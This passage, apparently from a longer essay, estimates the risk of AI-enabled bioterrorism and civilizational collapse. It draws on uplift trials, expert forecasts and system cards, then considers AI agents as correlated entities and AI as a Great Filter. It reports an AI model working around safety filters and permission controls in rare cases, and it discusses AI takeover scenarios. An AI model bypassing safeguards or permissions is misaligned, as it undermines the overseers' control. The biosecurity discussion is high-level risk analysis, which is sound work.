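Dividing the 1% by 89,000 people gives a P of about 10⁻⁷ per capable person, close to the value that Sotos and Cooper assumed. Righetti worked from different evidence, so the agreement gives their value some support. But his interval for the yearly chance of an attack runs from 0.1% to 8%, which allows a P anywhere from about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶. This P is also the probability of releasing a pathogen. The probability of causing an epidemic is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, and the probability of ending civilization must be even lower.

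The average combines groups with very different levels of risk. Biologists with doctorates are a minority of the capable people but account for about 70% of the attack risk. This makes a dangerous technology easier to manage in its early period than later. Bostrom has doubts about changing people's motives, but he thinks screening staff could make a real difference while only specialists in certain laboratories are able to cause a catastrophe.

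### What AI coaching does to the estimate

Righetti then considered a scenario in which AI systems become good at coaching people in laboratory work and planning. In it, a trial shows that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus within three months, and expert judges rate AI-assisted attack plans as satisfactory. Before any safeguards, the number of capable people rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises to about 1% (interval 0.15% to 12.75%), and expected deaths to 14,000 a year.

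Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the estimates. The reviewers' median estimate for the chance of an epidemic was 0.1% a year without the coaching and 0.6% with it, somewhat below Righetti's figures. They had read a draft of his reasoning first, so their broad agreement does not independently confirm his estimates. Their individual answers varied so widely that some reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap.

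In the scenario, E grows elevenfold but the chance of an epidemic grows only sevenfold, so the average P falls by about a third. Most of the newcomers are from groups that Righetti considers less likely to try, even after he doubles their rates to allow for better odds encouraging them.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) describes an argument for the opposite effect, Holden Karnofsky's view that the people able to make a biological weapon and the people who want to use one barely overlap, and that AI could give the second group the skills of the first. P would then rise along with E. In Righetti's model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only science graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their rate of attempts rises to one per million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

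The scenario may overestimate what novices can do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that AI gives lone actors mainly information and troubleshooting help, and that limited expertise and difficulty with the physical work still hold them back. Organized groups can do more with the same information because they can pool skills and equipment. Righetti's figures exclude such groups, as well as states and accidents, so they understate the total chance of an epidemic.

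### From an epidemic to the end of civilization

If Righetti's 0.15% a year stayed constant, the median wait for a lone-actor epidemic would be about 460 years. Sotos's model uses the chance that civilization ends, so converting this wait into a survival time also requires the share of epidemics that would end civilization. If that share were one in 1,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, the median lifetime would be about 460,000 years.

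| Yearly chance of an epidemic | Median wait for an epidemic | Median lifetime if one in 1,000 ends civilization |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% (Righetti's baseline) | 460 years | 460,000 years |
| 1.05% (with AI coaching) | 66 years | 66,000 years |

At the baseline rate, nearly half of all epidemics would have to end civilization for its median lifetime to be 1,000 years. With AI coaching, about one in 15 would have to.

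Righetti's figures don't suggest a share that large. An average toll of 2.5 million is about 0.03% of the world's population. In his most severe scenario, AI or other tools also help attackers find new viruses, and the average toll rises to ten million, with an upper estimate of 100 million. Bostrom counts civilization as devastated if at least 15% of humanity dies, now about 1.2 billion people, or if global output falls by more than half for over a decade. Sotos's threshold is higher still, since a devastated civilization could recover and transmit again.

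History is only a partial guide, because a designed pathogen could be worse than any natural one. But the specialists in Righetti's survey thought human-caused epidemics with more than 100 million deaths were much less likely than the record of natural epidemics implies.

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, goes further and argues that actors with few resources cannot produce an agent of global catastrophic reach at all. Such an agent must spread widely and be new to the defenders. Its spread depends mostly on the people or ecosystems it encounters, so nobody can calculate it from the design alone. A developer would need long and expensive testing under realistic conditions, which Montague considers at least tens of thousands of times harder than the earlier steps. Using a familiar disease avoids much of that work, but defenders already know about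 it and often have vaccines.

Montague acknowledges that empirical data are lacking, and his ratio is a judgement. His argument is weaker where a well-funded laboratory has already done the testing for its own purposes. Still, he identifies the kind of hard step that would keep weak actors out in Sandberg and Nelson's model. His argument also explains how tens of thousands of people might be able to make a virus while almost none could end civilization with one.

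Sotos argues that a pathogen might silence a civilization without killing most people. A crowded world depends on critical infrastructure and finely tuned industries, and their failure could cause enough social chaos to silence it. He also notes that pandemics have ended non-technical civilizations. But the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, and Europe's kingdoms, churches and universities survived. Modern societies are more interdependent, so they may break more easily, but they also know far more about disease. Sotos's criterion requires the silence to be permanent, and he offers no evidence about how likely that is.

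If Montague is right, only a few large, well-funded programmes could come close to meeting that criterion. The PubMed count and Righetti's 89,000 would then not help much in estimating E, and the relevant P would be that of governments and large organizations.

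## What carries over to widely available AI

Sotos's formula applies to any technology that could end a civilization, so it can describe some of the risks from AI. AI could teach people to make biological weapons, which would raise E for biotechnology. AI could also be the destructive technology itself, for example in an attack on computer networks. Finally, AI systems could be entities that trigger a destructive technology without a person deciding to. The evidence is best on teaching, because researchers can run experiments on it.

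### What novices can do with AI

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other tools. Most tests of biological uplift use written questions or plans. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) instead tested 153 novices in a Massachusetts laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The novices worked alone on tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence, with little instruction beyond each task's goal. The researchers randomly chose 77 of them to have access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

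Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, though chance could explain the difference. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core sequence by about 1.3, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 2.4.

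If AI had that effect on everyone in Righetti's estimate, the number of capable people would rise from 89,000 to about 117,000, or to 209,000 at the top of the interval, compared with 981,000 in his coaching scenario. In Sotos's model, a 1.3-fold increase in E shortens the median lifetime by about a quarter.

The trial was too small to rule out a larger effect. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to combine the tasks into a single project, so the trial gives little evidence on whether a novice could do all of this alone.

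The result may reflect wrong advice from the AI as well as people's inability to learn laboratory work from text. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the second explanation. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' notebooks and conversations and found that the AI had often given them wrong advice. One task began with choosing materials, which participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but only 29 went on to use a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded.

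If all 56 had received correct advice and succeeded at the same rate, about 23 would have succeeded. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who found the right combination may also have been better at the physical work. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial probably understates how much current models could help a novice.

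Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue more generally in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that inexperience is a weak defence. The cell-growing results partly support them, because more than half of the novices succeeded with only the internet. Hong and colleagues had expected the task to be much harder for people without a mentor.

AI helps novices far more when the work is on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison. The models came from the same period as those in the laboratory trial, so the difference in results must come mainly from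 the tasks and how people used the models. Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, which suggests that more practised users would gain more.

### From laboratory skill to risk

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts about overall risk in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the survey Righetti used for laboratory success rates. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI acquired several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Zhang and colleagues note that a leading model had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on one such test.

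Nobody can check these estimates directly, but the laboratory trial tested a related judgement. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 experts and forecasters to predict the trial's results. The median predictions were that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. After the respondents learned the results, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

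Parry and colleagues also asked what it would mean if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate of outbreak risk rose to 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in laboratory success roughly doubled the estimate. The smaller increase in risk is reasonable because an attacker faces other obstacles after the laboratory work. The estimate also covers accidental releases, which mostly depend on people who already have the skills.

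Developers run their own tests before releasing a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon and, with some uncertainty, that it cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The ability to develop new weapons matters more for Sotos's E. If Montague is right that a globally catastrophic agent must be new to the defenders, helping more people make known weapons would add few entities.

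Anthropic had expert teams use the later Mythos 5.2 on two difficult scenarios. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, yet 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). These self-reports are weaker evidence than a comparison group would be. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of the second threshold but doubts that this kind of test would reveal a sudden jump in advance. MCNAIR, which reviewed the assessment of Mythos 5.1, urged Anthropic to run larger human trials and work with outsiders on independent assessments.

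### Ability without discipline

Having more people capable of destruction would matter less if almost none of them wanted to cause harm. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that AI may separate destructive ability from the discipline that used to come with it. Years of training select for patience and usually give people a career they would not want to lose, but someone who gets the same ability from an AI system may have neither the patience nor the career.

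As in Karnofsky's argument, P would then rise along with E. Suppose 100,000 people are able to release a pathogen and each has a P of 10⁻⁷ per year, which gives one release every 100 years on average. AI then gives another 900,000 people the ability. If the newcomers have a P of 3 × 10⁻⁸, there is a release about every 27 years. If they have a P of 10⁻⁶, there is almost one a year.

Righetti's figures support the lower value, because he thinks biologists are more likely to try if they are aware of the option and have a better chance of success. Amodei's argument implies that experts tend to be more restrained. Both effects could be real, but AI would weaken the first, since it can also make other people aware of the option and improve their chances. There have been too few serious attempts to tell which effect is larger.

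Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who developed the risk-chain model with Sandberg, argue that AI companies focus on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect states and terrorist groups. They also want separate safety tests for chemical weapons, explosives and non-contagious biological agents, which involve different technical steps.

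Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes their article and is even more sceptical. He grants that an AI system without safeguards might help someone handle and grow an organism, but thinks obtaining the right strain and dispersing it would remain big obstacles. He also asks why an angry loner would not simply buy a gun. His point about dispersal is weaker for a contagious agent, which Sotos notes would be simpler, though not effortless, to deliver.

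The criticism of the focus on individuals is strongest when the harm is the end of civilization. AI adds an entity to E only if it supplies everything the person or group still lacks. A loner who lacks ten things and gets help with five still doesn't count toward E, while a state programme that lacks one thing could count with modest help. Anthropic judged that its earlier Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Lone attackers may still matter more for smaller disasters because there are many more of them.

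### How access changes E

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can block requests, watch for misuse and withdraw access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model with two levels of access. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards. If the safeguards work, only approved users, a small fraction of all users, can use the dangerous capabilities.

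Safeguards can fail. In Zhang and colleagues' study, which used models from 2025, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information. Stricter blocking, however, stops more legitimate research. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Vetting users by credentials alone is a poor test of intent, because the people with the best reasons for access include trained biologists, the group that Righetti considers most likely to attempt an attack.

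None of these controls applies to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Users can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. The best open-weight models are only some months behind the strongest hosted ones, so restricting a hosted model mainly delays the spread of its capabilities.

Delaying wide access to a capability achieves little by itself. If a capability raised EP from 0.001 to 0.01 once everyone had it, the median lifetime would be about 69 years. Restricting it for six months, until an open-weight model caught up, would add about five months to the median. But if defenders used those six months to halve the eventual hazard rate, the median would rise to about 139 years.

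### AI as the means of attack

Software security already involves a race of this kind. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before the fixes reached websites. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the release, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass attacks.

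The defenders found the flaws before any known attack and could copy the fix around the world almost immediately. They might lack these advantages against a pathogen. But a software fix protects only the sites that install it, and attackers can study it to learn what the flaw was.

The case doesn't show whether a cyberattack could end a civilization. Even a mass attack on websites would probably have caused repairable damage, whereas Sotos's criterion is permanent silence. An attack that did lasting damage to electricity and communications would come closer, but the attackers would have to prevent recovery everywhere. One successful defence is also weak evidence about P, since nobody knows how many people had the means to attack and chose not to.

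Sotos gives two reasons to take repeated attacks seriously. The first is that there are many possible ways to end a civilization, and blocking one leaves the others. He compares them to a stock of "zero-day" exploits, which use software flaws that defenders don't yet know about. The second is that a defence is useless unless someone decides to activate it in time, so the systems that make such decisions are targets too. A cyberattack might therefore do the most harm by delaying the response to something else, such as a pandemic.

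### AI systems as entities

Sotos allows machine intelligences to count towards E if they possess civilization-ending technology. How to count them is less obvious, because his formula assumes that entities act independently, but copies of one AI model have the same parameters and therefore the same flaws.

Suppose 1,000 AI agents each have a P of one in 10,000. If they are independent and any one of them could end civilization, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 9.5%, and the LD50 is about 7 years. If they are copies that always fail together, they count as a single entity, so the yearly chance is only 0.01% and the LD50 is about 6,900 years.

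But agents failing together is more dangerous than agents failing independently if no agent could do enough damage alone to end civilization. Each might control a small part of a power grid, for example, so that at least 500 would have to fail in the same year.

| Yearly chance that civilization ends | One agent is enough | At least 500 must act |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 independent agents | 9.5% | practically zero |
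| 1,000 agents that fail together | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Assuming independence can therefore also understate the danger. Sotos's formula leaves out the case where many agents are needed, because no single agent would count as an entity. Real copies would fall between the two rows, since they share the same flaws but work on different tasks for different people.

Independent failures also give more warning. People would normally see a few agents fail long before 500 failed in one year, and could correct the rest. But copies that share a flaw that appears only in an unusual situation might all have perfect records until that situation arose.

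Data on current systems cannot supply a value for P. During internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model worked around safety filters or broken permission controls in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, or fewer than 100 per million. In those cases the model was trying to complete a user's task, and Anthropic found no overtly malicious actions. These figures show that rare failures add up with heavy use, but they don't measure how often an AI system would cause a catastrophe.

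Sotos suggests that malware could also spread through a civilization of networked machine intelligences, as a disease spreads through a population. He expects designed software to vary less than evolved organisms, which would make such a civilization comparatively easy to attack. Replacing biological bodies with machines might not remove the danger.

### Whether AI could be the Great Filter

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, the astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) suggests that AI itself may explain why we have found no signs of other civilizations. He argues that AI advances much faster than space travel, so civilizations face its dangers while they still live on one planet. Rival groups might give AI control of weapons and start a nuclear war that destroys both people and machines. Later, a superintelligence, an AI far beyond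 human ability, might eliminate its makers. Garrett concludes that a communicating civilization typically lasts 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values for the other terms in the Drake equation, the Galaxy would then hold only one or two such civilizations at a time.

Garrett gets his figure by assuming that the disaster comes before a civilization can settle other planets, not by estimating a hazard rate. In Sotos's model, a mean lifetime of 200 years corresponds to an EP of 0.005. About 8% of civilizations would still last 500 years, which is far too many for the near-total filter Sotos describes.

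A more basic problem is that an AI that outlived its makers could keep transmitting and spread through space. Under Sotos's criterion, a takeover by such an AI might not end the civilization, even if all its makers died. Garrett acknowledges that machine civilizations would be especially well suited to space travel, and treats the absence of any sign of them as further evidence of a filter. But a filter would explain that absence only if the AI died out too. His argument therefore fits a nuclear war that destroys both the makers and their AI, but not a superintelligence that kills its makers and survives.

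Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, develops this objection. He argues that a civilization with self-sustaining, AI-run industry in space would have good reasons to send probes to other stars, if only to preserve itself. Accelerating a 10-kilogram probe to a hundredth of the speed of light takes only about 12.5 gigawatt-hours. Since we have noticed no such probes, he infers that no old civilization of this kind arose within reach of the Solar System. But he also expects the probes to be small and quiet, so our failure to notice any is weaker evidence than he suggests.

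Garrett has since argued, in *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025), that advanced civilizations may be common and long-lived but soon abandon the technologies we know how to detect. He supposes that a technology becomes a million times more capable between when we could first detect it and when we no longer could. This takes about 500 years if capability doubles every 25 years, and about 100 if it doubles every five. AI could shorten the period to a few decades. If he is right, a civilization could become undetectable to us within a century and still survive for millions of years, so we could not infer its hazard rate from its silence.
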